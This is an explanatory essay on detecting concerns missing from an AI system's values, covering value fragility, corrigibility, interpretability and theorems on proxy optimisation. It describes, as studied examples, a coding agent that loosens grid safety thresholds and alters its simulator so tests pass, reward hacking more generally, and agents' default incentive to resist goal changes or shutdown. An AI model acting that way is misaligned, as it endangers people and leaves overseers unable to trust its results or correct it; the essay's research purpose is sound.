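# Detecting Concerns That Are Missing from an AI System's Values

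## Missing concerns and the argument that human value is fragile

An AI system can do harm without pursuing a harmful goal if its choices take no account of something that matters to people. Much of the research on AI safety studies systems that deceive their users or pursue aims their makers never intended. Those faults give investigators something to find, but a missing concern may not. Whether anyone can detect missing concerns, by reading a model's internals or by testing how it chooses, is an open problem. How much effort the problem deserves depends on how much damage a single missing concern can do.

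Suppose a home-care service with 400 elderly clients hands its planning to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that reads records, draws up schedules and sends them out without waiting for approval. The service has given it rules about medication times, washing, meals, carers' hours and driving costs, and the agent does well on all of them. One client, Mrs Pruitt, is 84 and widowed and lives at the end of a long lane. The same carer used to stay forty minutes every morning, and this was usually Mrs Pruitt's only conversation of the day. The agent finds that a fifteen-minute call by whichever carer is nearest delivers the same tablets and breakfast in fewer paid hours, so it changes her plan and those of ninety other clients. The agent isn't trying to make anyone lonely, but it doesn't consider loneliness when it plans.

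A *consideration* is a fact or value that counts for or against an option, as Mrs Pruitt's loneliness counts against the short call. A *concern* is a system's standing tendency to let a given consideration affect its choices. The agent has a concern for punctual medicine but none for loneliness, and this lack is an *omission* if the people affected would want it to have one. The agent also has no concern for the colour of the carers' cars, but that isn't an omission because nobody minds, so an omission depends on people's wishes as well as on the system. The agent pursues a cheap plan that meets the listed needs, which is a *proxy* for what people want from home care. A concern can fail at several stages, from the model never learning a concept to the model having the concept and ignoring it.

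### Yudkowsky's argument

The service could fix the problem with Mrs Pruitt's mornings in an afternoon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks an omission in a far more powerful system could lead to the loss of nearly everything of value. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit, reliably and in detail, human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

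Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He describes a mind with almost the whole specification of human value, lacking only the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It works out the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether anyone has discovered, loved or befriended anything. A third values everything people value except subjective experience, so it fills the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible. He writes that losing some values would still leave a decent future, but that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin it.

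The mind without boredom has only goals that people share, and the experience it replays is one that anybody would be glad to have once. In this it differs from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose goal, turning all the matter it can reach into paperclips, is one no person shares. An inspector who went through the values of the mind without boredom one at a time would approve them all. To find the fault, the inspector would have to think of something that isn't on the list, or wait and see the result.

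In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that one missing concern would lose nearly all value, and not just its own share. The argument is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Suppose a machine maximises a slightly wrong measure of value. Among familiar options, the wrong measure and the right one rise and fall together. A powerful search covers a much larger set of options, where the two can diverge so far that the top scorer on the wrong measure is no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random. The home-care case works the same way on a small scale. Among the plans a human coordinator would think of, any plan that gets breakfast to Mrs Pruitt also gets her some company,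 since carers talk while they work. Once the options include a pill dispenser and a weekly box of ready meals, a plan can get her breakfast without giving her any company.

Carlsmith considers this argument well short of airtight, and notes that it still needs an explanation of when and why the two measures diverge, which formal results on omitted attributes partly provide. He also passes on a point from the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's three minds are quite specific kinds of "slightly different" from humans. Yudkowsky has sometimes made a much more general claim, that if you start with an exact specification of worthwhile happiness and mutate it, the value of the result falls off rapidly. Three cases in which a whole dimension of value is missing don't show that. They are good evidence about omissions, but Yudkowsky picked them for being terrible, so they leave open what share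 of possible omissions would be ruinous and what share would merely be regrettable.

Even in the boredom case, which Yudkowsky chose as his clearest example, what counts as a missing value depends on whom you ask. Carlsmith has friends who would accept repeating the best experience forever, or living inside an experience machine. They might change their minds on reflection. If they didn't, their values would also be ruinous by Yudkowsky's standard, and so would those of many other people.

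### Would a capable system pick up boredom by itself?

One objection to the argument is that a machine built without boredom would develop something like it anyway, because any competent explorer, whatever its final goals, has to try new things in order to do science or build spaceships. Yudkowsky anticipated a version of this objection in the essay, and readers pressed it in the comments, which are preserved in a thread titled *What is human morals and metamorals?* One reader argued that when a creature with roughly human brain power does the same thing over and over, it is probably stuck with an option that is better than the nearby alternatives but worse than something further off.

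The reply in *Value is Fragile* rests on the trade-off between exploration (looking for better options) and exploitation (using the best one found so far). Suppose a man has 1,000 evenings to spend in a town with 50 restaurants, and cares only about the quality of his dinners. He might spend 100 evenings trying each restaurant twice, and should then eat at the best one for the remaining 900. Trying new places is useful to him only while it might improve later dinners. Someone who wants novelty for its own sake would behave much like him for the first 100 evenings, but quite differently afterwards. Yudkowsky expects the vast majority of possible goal-maximisers to behave like the first diner, exploring efficiently for a while and then choosing the best option again and again.

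Human boredom is also oddly selective for a general-purpose tool. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* reproduces a summary of Yudkowsky's essay "In Praise of Boredom", published on 18 January 2009. People don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but they do want to get bored with one level of one video game, even if the pixels change shade. A machine that explores only to find better options has no reason to make the same distinctions.

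In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, two readers discuss Deep Blue, a chess computer whose scoring function had about 8,000 parts. One argued that you could throw all the parts away and still rebuild an equally good machine, provided you knew that the aim was to win at chess. He thought human values were implementation details of the same kind. The other answered that if Deep Blue had enjoyed those parts for their own sake, whether or not they won games, losing them would have been a disaster for it. The dispute depends on whether people value something like novelty only for what it leads to, in which case a good enough optimiser will rediscover it, or for itself, in which case nothing forces an optimiser to keep it.

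Yudkowsky has the better argument on that point. But commenters in the thread raised some fair doubts about how soon the exploring stops, though nobody there had a way to test any of the claims. One thought that evolution might more easily produce a creature that explores forever than one that explores for a while and then quits. Another accepted that relentless pursuit of a badly chosen goal would give a dull universe, but held that only a single agent with a lasting advantage over all others could be so relentless. The economist Robin Hanson had read all the supporting essays and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, and Yudkowsky replied that people use the values evolution gave them when they judge its path to be lucky. One participant rated the probability of human-like boredom as "medium" for an alien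 species that had evolved and "low" for a paperclip maximiser.

The dispute matters for detection even if nobody builds a galaxy-sized optimiser, because a concern that an agent holds only as a means can look the same as one it holds for its own sake, as long as it serves the agent's other goals. Suppose that lonely clients phone the emergency line a lot, and that each call costs the home-care service money. The agent might then schedule longer visits, and an observer would conclude that it cares about loneliness. If the service moved to a cheaper phone contract, the agent would shorten the visits again.

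### Correction, and who notices

If nobody can be sure of writing down everything that matters, one response is to build systems that let people correct them afterwards, a property usually called *corrigibility*. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced the work by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong that brought the idea into AI research. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators "regard as a corrective intervention". By default, an agent with a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, because after the change it would no longer work towards the old one. Their test case was a shutdown button. The agent should shut down safely when someone presses the button, have no incentive to block or cause the press, and pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it builds. None of the designs they examined met every requirement.

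Later papers claim more progress. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality. Nayebi favours a small set of safety values, arguing that alignment becomes intractable when there are too many objectives, even for agents with unlimited computing power. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a method for making almost any goal corrigible. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates to its goal without losing any reward by doing so, and chooses by that prediction alone, without planning further ahead. Since the prediction assumes that no update will come, the agent gains nothing by resisting one. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in gridworlds (small simulated grids that an agent moves around in) and in language models given the method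 in their prompts.

All of this depends on somebody seeing a need for correction. A system can cooperate with a corrective intervention only if its creators regard the intervention as corrective, and Hudson's designated channels carry only the requests that people make. The home-care agent could be perfectly corrigible, and schedule longer visits the same afternoon the manager asked for them. But the manager may never ask, because the screen shows medicine on time, mileage down and no complaints, and Mrs Pruitt is unlikely to call to say she is lonely.

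Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses "corrigible" in a broader sense that partly addresses this problem. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he describes a corrigible system as one that also helps its users find out whether they built the right thing and keeps them informed so that they avoid unpleasant surprises. He argues that such a system improves over time, because even an agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can work out that the overseer would like it to understand better. There would then be a "broad basin of attraction", a range of slightly wrong starting points that all lead towards good outcomes. If he is right, omissions are much less worrying than *Value is Fragile* suggests, because a system with a gap in its values would help to close it.

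Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, doubts that helpfulness can do this much without first settling what people value. He imagines a valet whose ageing employer wants help choosing a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes one good. Whatever the valet mentions will shape the employer's criteria, and no neutral selection is available. In the discussion that followed, Christiano proposed asking the AI what it is trying to achieve, then testing its answer with related questions. A dishonest system would have to tell many connected lies, and inconsistencies would expose it. The reply was that an honest system with a lopsided grasp of moral philosophy could answer every question truthfully, and the user could still be led to a wrong conclusion "without detecting anything wrong". Christiano agreed that his approach does not remove moral error, and ranked that as a lower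 priority than corrigibility. The objection is serious for omissions because his test catches systems that have something to hide. The home-care agent would accurately describe its plan if asked what it was trying to achieve.

Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, shifted the doubt to the overseer, whose own values may be off. If a contemporary ideology leads people to underweight a moral concern, for instance, an AI that faithfully follows their corrections will inherit the gap. For both the people and the AI to end up with the right values, there would have to be a broad basin around the right human values as well, and other approaches to alignment could then rely on it too. One commenter guessed that the basin is thick along some dimensions and very thin along others. This seems plausible but doesn't identify which omissions fall along the thin dimensions,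 and the dispute is still open.

### Looking inside a model

If neither an AI system nor its users will reliably notice a missing concern, someone has to look for it. One place to look is inside the network, which is the work of a field called *mechanistic interpretability*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field into two approaches. Researchers can take a network apart and try to work out what each piece does, or they can start with a human concept, such as loneliness, and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. The second approach works only for concepts that someone has already thought of.

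**Activations** are the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. When the agent reads the line "widowed, lives alone", each layer of the network turns it into a long list of numbers and passes the list to the next layer. A different line produces different numbers, and none of the numbers are labeled.

A **feature** is a direction or pattern in those numbers that stands for one concept. Single artificial neurons can respond to several unrelated things, so they don't each stand for one concept, as researchers once hoped. Many concepts seem to correspond instead to a pattern spread over many neurons, and the strength of the pattern indicates how strongly the concept is present. A bereavement feature might respond strongly to "widowed in March" and faintly to "lives alone". Networks can apparently represent more features than they have neurons, provided that only a few are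 active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues note that not every concept in every model is represented this way.

A **sparse autoencoder** is a small second network that researchers train to separate these overlapping patterns. It learns a large dictionary of features and has to rebuild the activations from a few entries at a time. Given Mrs Pruitt's record, it might return "old age", "rural address" and "tablets at eight". Researchers find out what an entry means by looking at the texts that activate it. The rebuilding loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model performed like one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary may also lack a concept that the model has. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good entry for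 refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat conversations had one.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen concept from a model's activations. Suppose the home-care service has 500 records of clients whom carers describe as lonely and 500 of clients who are not. A researcher runs all of them through the agent's model, trains the probe on most of the activations and tests it on the rest. If the probe sorts the unseen records well, the activations contain information related to loneliness. But the probe may have learned only to spot the words "lives alone", and Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations. Even a very good probe does not show whether the agent uses the information when it plans.

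An **intervention** changes the input or the network's internal activity and compares the outputs. A researcher can edit one line of Mrs Pruitt's record so that a daughter now lives with her, and see whether the visit gets shorter or longer. Or the researcher can turn up the loneliness feature inside the network while the agent draws up the plan. If Mrs Pruitt still gets fifteen minutes from whoever is nearest, however high the feature is set, that is evidence that the agent lacks a concern about loneliness, even if a probe can detect her loneliness in the activations.

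## What leaving out one value does to the outcome

Someone who finds that a system lacks a concern still has to work out how much that matters, and Yudkowsky's hand-picked cases aren't enough to determine this. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) mathematically modeled an agent whose objective covers only part of what a person wants, and proved under what conditions the person's losses have no limit.

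### Attributes, resources and floors

In the model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called *attributes*. Each measures something the person cares about, and more of it is always better. A *utility* function turns the list into one number for how good the state is. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so a cost function rules out states in which all of them are high. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

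The person can act on the world only through a robot, and nobody could give the robot a complete list of what matters. The robot therefore works from a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It raises the proxy step by step, within the available resources, until the proxy can go no higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the robot gets there.

They prove that if the robot settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. Suppose a missing attribute ended above its floor. The robot could then lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it hadn't settled after all. The robot lowers the missing attributes only because doing so frees resources.

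Their example is a site that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Utility is the sum of these four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The state that maximises this proxy has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rose for a while, flattened out and then dropped below its starting point, whichever pair of attributes went into the proxy.

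As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, missing attributes can be at their floors without disaster. A large loss is guaranteed when two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction always makes it either impossible or bad (mathematically, the set of feasible states above any given utility is *compact*). Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less for the resources it takes from the others. Second, a missing attribute has a floor low enough for things to get very bad before the robot reaches it. Given the first condition, for any level of utility, however low, a sufficiently low floor guarantees that the robot ends up below that level, for every proxy that leaves something out and however the robot searches.

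### Twelve hours of carers' time

A small example shows what determines the size of the loss. Suppose the home-care agent has 12 hours to divide among washing (*a* hours), meals (*b* hours) and company (*c* hours). Let the true value of a plan be √a + √b + √c, so that each extra hour on an activity adds less value than the one before. The best plan is 4 hours of each, which has a value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

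An agent whose objective omits company maximises √a + √b. It chooses 6, 6 and 0 hours, for a true value of 4.90. If it gives company a tenth of the proper weight, it maximises √a + √b + 0.1√c, and company gets 0.06 hours, or under four minutes. With square roots, hours are proportional to the square of the weight, so company gets only a hundredth of the time that each of the other two gets. Even so, the true value rises to 5.13.

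Now let the true value be ln a + ln b + ln c, the sum of the natural logarithms. The best plan is still 4, 4 and 4, but the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero.

| The agent's objective | Plan under square roots | True value | Plan under logarithms | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at full weight | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.16 |
| Company at a tenth of its weight | 5.97, 5.97, 0.06 | 5.13 | 5.71, 5.71, 0.57 | 2.93 |
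| Company omitted | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 6, 6, 0 | no lower limit |

The harm depends on whether the other goods can make up for the missing one. If an hour of anything were worth the same as an hour of anything else, the true value would be a + b + c, and omitting company would do no harm, because 6 + 6 + 0 is still 12. If the true value is a sum of square roots, extra washing and meals make up for part of the loss. If it is a sum of logarithms, no amount of washing and meals makes up for having no company.

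Zero weight can also have a different kind of effect from a small weight. Under logarithms, any positive weight on company leaves some company in the plan and keeps the total finite, while zero weight does neither. Under square roots, the value falls smoothly to 4.90 as the weight shrinks to zero. But even under logarithms a tiny weight isn't safe. The plan is worth 0.76 at a hundredth of the proper weight and −1.53 at a thousandth. An inspector would therefore want to know how strong a concern is, as well as whether it exists.

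### Letting the person change the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to prevent this loss. One is to have the robot keep every missing attribute unchanged. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. However, the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried limiting how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain hard to build.

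Another remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could greatly reduce a missing attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the person had time to react. In the worst case, the person does best by switching it off at once. The remedy can work if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers a missing attribute only when raising a listed one requires it. The person should then list the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and update the list when that ranking changes. As long as the robot moves slowly compared with the person's reactions, each step increases utility, until the attributes in the proxy and the best one outside it add the same utility per unit of resources.

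Combining the two remedies works better still. The person names only the attribute with the most to gain and the one with the least, and the robot trades between them without changing the rest. Suppose the home-care plan starts at 2, 4 and 6 hours, which is worth 5.86 under the square-root values. The manager tells the agent to rebalance washing and company and to leave meals alone. The agent moves to 4, 4 and 4, the best possible plan. In the model, repeating this kind of step always leads to the best state.

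The model assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world and always knows how much each attribute matters. It limits only how many attributes the person can pass to the robot at a time. But the home-care manager may never think to list companionship.

### The designer who never thought of lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who overlooks a concern. The designer wants a robot to reach a target on a map, preferably over dirt rather than grass, and writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the robot does. The function works well on every map the designer had in mind, but none of those maps has lava, which the designer never thought of. On a new map with lava, a robot that takes the function literally will walk straight across the lava, because the function doesn't penalize it.

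The proposed solution treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot assumes that the designer chose a function that would produce good behaviour on the original maps. That choice is consistent with any view about lava, since lava made no difference on those maps. So the robot considers many possible true rewards, including some that heavily penalise lava, and picks a cautious route that does reasonably well under the worst of them.

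This lets a system distinguish "the designer doesn't mind lava" from "the designer never considered lava", which a plain zero in the reward function can't do. It works only if the robot can tell lava apart from dirt and grass, and the robot would also avoid a harmless new carpet for the same reason. In home care, it might keep the agent from replacing a visit with a pill dispenser if dispensers had never come up before. It wouldn't help if short visits by a changing set of carers had always been among the options, because the designer's failure to object would look like consent.

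### When the loss is small

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) accepts the theorem about floors but argues that the compactness condition doesn't pick out the harmful cases. Suppose, adapting one of Neth's examples, that we divide 20 units between happiness and beauty, with at least one unit for each, and value the result by adding the base-2 logarithms of the two amounts. The best division is 10 and 10, worth about 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to 19 and 1, worth about 4.25. If the world starts at 8 and 8, worth 6, the proxy makes it worse. If it starts at 4 and 4, worth 4, the proxy makes it slightly better, even though it omits half of what matters. The compactness condition holds either way, because it concerns what would happen if the floors were lower. A badly run care service might well gain from an agent whose values have a serious omission.

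Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value, although a proxy can obviously fail where there is a limit to how bad things get. The twelve-hour example supports this objection. Multiplying the three numbers, a × b × c, ranks the plans in the same order as adding their logarithms, but the product never goes below zero. On this scale the best plan scores 64, the plan that results from giving company a tenth of its original weight scores 18.7, and the plan that results from omitting company scores 0. So "no lower limit" in the table partly reflects the choice of scale, but omitting company removes everything worth having in the plan on either scale.

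*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which leaving out one value does no harm, but leaving out two does. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. The paper defines a proxy reward as *hackable* if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen isn't hackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is truly worse. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen and the bedroom is hackable, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic, worth 1, to cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

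Getting the weights wrong works in a similar way. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy counts each as 1, nothing goes wrong. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot still prefers the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, to the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues offer the intuition that a proxy can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes. This is only a rough guide. Suppose the attic is worth 10, the bedroom 11 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The kitchen matters far less than either of the other rooms, yet the robot prefers the bedroom alone, worth 11, to the attic and kitchen together, worth 12.

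The harmless case also depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If it can clean a room on some days and not on others, a proxy that omits the kitchen can score worse behaviour higher, even when each room is worth 1. Cleaning only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, scores 0.6 on the proxy and is truly worth 0.6. Cleaning the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day scores 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a system can mix its actions with any probabilities, the only proxies that can't be hacked are those that rank all behaviour as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where either the proxy or the true reward scores all behaviour equally. They add that their definition is very strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

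### Nothing missing, and still a bad outcome

An objective can go wrong even when it includes every concern. Neth pointed out that some proxies leave out attributes, while others include them all but combine them too simply. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every attribute people care about and differ from true utility only in how they trade one attribute against another. A state is *efficient* if no attribute can go up without another going down. If the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives true value down to a given level exactly when some efficient state has a true value at or below that level.

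They illustrate this with a restaurant agent that buys ingredients on a budget. It cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are, and has accurate data on both. Spending the whole budget on the cheapest ingredients is an efficient choice, because more satisfaction would mean fewer meals. So some objective that includes customer satisfaction still leads the agent to sacrifice all of it.

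In the home-care example, any plan that uses all 12 hours is efficient, including 12 hours of washing. An agent that maximises a + 0.9b + 0.9c would choose that plan, because an hour of washing always adds slightly more to its total than an hour of anything else. Under the square-root values, the plan scores 3.46, while the plan chosen by the agent with no concern for company scores 4.90. The first agent does worse even though it gives company nine-tenths of the weight it gives washing, because it treats the hours as interchangeable and so values a client's eleventh hour of washing more than her first hour of company.

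The two sets of theorems differ in strength, though. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, every proxy that omits something people value leads to large losses. Cross and colleagues prove only that some complete proxies do, and they say they haven't shown how likely this is. Estimating the likelihood would require assumptions about which objectives training tends to produce. In another of their models, training can guarantee that the agent's values match people's almost everywhere, but a catastrophic agent can still get through. Such an agent has a narrow spike of false value at the worst state, and they admit this spike is unnatural.

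*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a less contrived example of a small error with severe results. An agent can collect a large reward M at its real goal, but it then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can collect M again. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays on the stepping stone indefinitely and never reaches the goal. The error here is an extra value, placed on something that is useful only as a means. So the mild result for a small weight under square roots doesn't mean that small errors are mild in general.

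### Does it take extreme optimisation?

A reasonable objection is that the theorems describe systems that push their objectives as far as they will go, and real systems don't. The losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model occur in the long run, and Neth observes that the model doesn't determine how long that is without further assumptions. Cross and colleagues prove their results as optimising power grows without limit.

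In the twelve-hour example, most of the loss comes from removing the last hour of company. An agent with no concern for company starts from the best plan under square roots, which is worth 6, and moves hours away from company. With 2 hours of company left, the plan is worth 5.89, a loss of 0.11. With 1 hour left, it is worth 5.69. Removing the final hour lowers the value by another 0.79, more than twice the loss from the previous three hours combined. An agent that stopped halfway would do very little harm, but for the same reason, a manager watching the results would get hardly any warning before the worst of the damage.

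Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) centre their argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* on capability. They study objectives that score outcomes and stay fixed while the agent acts. A humanoid robot running an untrained network will fall over and lie there, useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In a more everyday example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch any one such failure after spotting it, but there are far too many possible failures to list beforehand.

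They support this with a lower bound on how much information the designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, since relying on a single safe outcome fails if that outcome is impossible. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

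How frightening this is depends on the size of the bound. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, each is attainable with a chance of one in a million, and the agent must be safe half the time. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. It grows in direct proportion as outcomes get harder to attain, so at a chance of one in a trillion it would be about 300 gigabytes. It grows much more slowly as safe outcomes get rarer. If only one outcome in a million were safe, the original 300 kilobytes would roughly quadruple. The bound also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, a harsh assumption about a system that learns from examples. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that it stays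 large if the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable.

They also prove that weaker optimisation can be better than none. If a penalty keeps the agent close to a safe starting policy, even a proxy with very little information can give better results than having no agent, provided that some of the safe policies that look equally good are in fact better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Cross and colleagues similarly recommend looking at designs such as *quantilizers*, which choose from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best. However, a restrained system also does less good.

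Some evidence suggests that ordinary amounts of optimisation can be enough to cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and co-authors, who deliberately built flawed proxies in a range of environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Neth cites work by Gao and co-authors in which systems trained against a simplified model of the true reward followed the same curve, improving at first and then getting worse. However, Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

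So the objection is a good reason to doubt that a missing concern in a present-day system would lead to the loss of nearly everything, but a much weaker reason to expect no harm. The agent that shortened Mrs Pruitt's visits only had to compare a few plans. Real options are discrete, so an agent can switch from a plan with plenty of company to one with almost none, and nothing in its objective counts against the switch.

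Marklund and colleagues point out another difference between today's systems and the models. Companies often stop training early and deploy a system with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything while people use it. Some researchers worry that it may behave as though it were. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when a frozen system is safe.

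## What an omission is and whether it leaves a trace

An omission is easy to see in a formula. The home-care agent maximised √a + √b, which has no term for company. A trained neural network has no such formula to read, so a definition of omission that works for networks has to refer to the choices they make.

A system omits a consideration over some range of situations if changing only that consideration never changes the system's choices in that range, and the people affected would want it to. For the home-care agent, a researcher could copy all 400 client records, changing only how much company the client has in each copy. If the agent plans the same visits for both versions of every record, it has no concern for loneliness in its routine planning. Mrs Pruitt would want it to consider loneliness, so this is an omission.

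Everything else has to stay the same because widowed clients tend to be older and frailer, so an agent that gives them longer visits may be responding to frailty. The definition needs a range of situations because the same model might comfort Mrs Pruitt on the phone and still take no account of her loneliness when it draws up the rota. If the agent chooses with some randomness, a consideration may make one plan more likely without guaranteeing it, so the researcher should compare how often each plan comes up over many runs.

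### Four points at which a concern can fail

Mrs Pruitt's fifteen-minute call could come about in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

The model may lack the relevant concept, such as loneliness. Software trained only on rotas, mileage and medication charts might treat the entry "widowed in March" only as a reason to remove a key-holder. Nothing inside it would connect that entry with "lives alone" or "keeps the carer talking at the door". A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing almost certainly has a concept of loneliness, so this failure is more likely in narrow systems, or for considerations that people have hardly written about.

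The model may have the concept, but the situation doesn't activate it. The agent writes three good paragraphs about isolation when asked for an essay on old age. But when it fills in the rota from ninety records with columns for tablets, meals and miles, the concept stays inactive. A one-line instruction to consider whether a client gets lonely might be enough to bring back the forty-minute visit.

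The concept may be active without affecting the choice. For example, the agent writes in its working notes that Mrs Pruitt appears isolated, then gives her the same plan it would have given a client who lives with her grandchildren. A reminder won't help in this case, so someone would have to change the model's training or give it a firm rule.

Finally, the concept may have too small an effect, or one that vanishes in unusual cases. The agent might give isolated clients only two extra minutes, or give them twenty-five on most days and none when three carers are off sick. It might recognise the loneliness of a widow but not that of a woman whose husband sits beside her with advanced dementia. A concern that is too weak isn't strictly an omission, because it still changes some choices, but it can do nearly as much harm. A concern that disappears whenever carers are off sick is an omission on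 those days.

The psychologist James Rest drew up a similar scheme for people. He distinguished between being aware of how one's actions affect others and of the possible responses (moral sensitivity), judging what is right, being motivated to do it, and carrying it through. Someone can fail at any one of these and do well at the rest. Rest did not list lacking the relevant concept as a separate failure, presumably because most adults have the concepts that everyday moral life requires.

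A system can't reason its way back to a feature that it never noticed. *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (Tsu, 2020) discusses the philosopher Barbara Herman's answer to this problem within Kant's ethics. A Kantian agent states the principle behind an intended action and asks whether everyone could act on it. The principle has to mention the relevant features of the situation, so the agent must identify them first. Herman proposed *rules of moral salience*, which mark certain kinds of feature, such as lying or helping, as morally important. An agent who lacks the rule for a feature could reason without error about a description that leaves that feature out.

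Tsu doubts that any list of such rules could be complete, since almost any feature can matter in the right context. The colour of a man's shoelaces matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones on their date. Herman might reply that the rule about promises already covers the shoelaces. Tsu then imagines a man who takes his promises seriously but forgets the laces after a long day's work. If his girlfriend reminds him and he puts them on at once, he evidently had the concern all along. He lapsed once but still tends to keep his promises, whereas an agent that never considers loneliness while it plans has no comparable tendency in its planning, however well it would respond to a reminder.

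Some evidence suggests that language models can be worse at noticing what is morally relevant than at reasoning about it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave short stories to six models released in 2024 and early 2025, and to members of the public. Each had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 people then compared the answers in pairs. The first experiment used stories from published research, from which the researchers had already removed most irrelevant details. Four of the six models picked out the relevant features better than the public did. The second experiment used twelve new stories that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the models did worse than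 the public at picking out the features and none did better, but all six still did about as well as the public at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

The gap was not large. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the biggest deficit, the estimate implies that raters would prefer its list of features to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. The human answers were also better than typical, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several for each story. They acknowledge that a model can't weight a feature it misses, so the scores for noticing and weighting aren't independent. Newer models have long since replaced all six, so the study is better evidence that a model's ability to notice features can differ from its ability to reason about them than it is about any current system.

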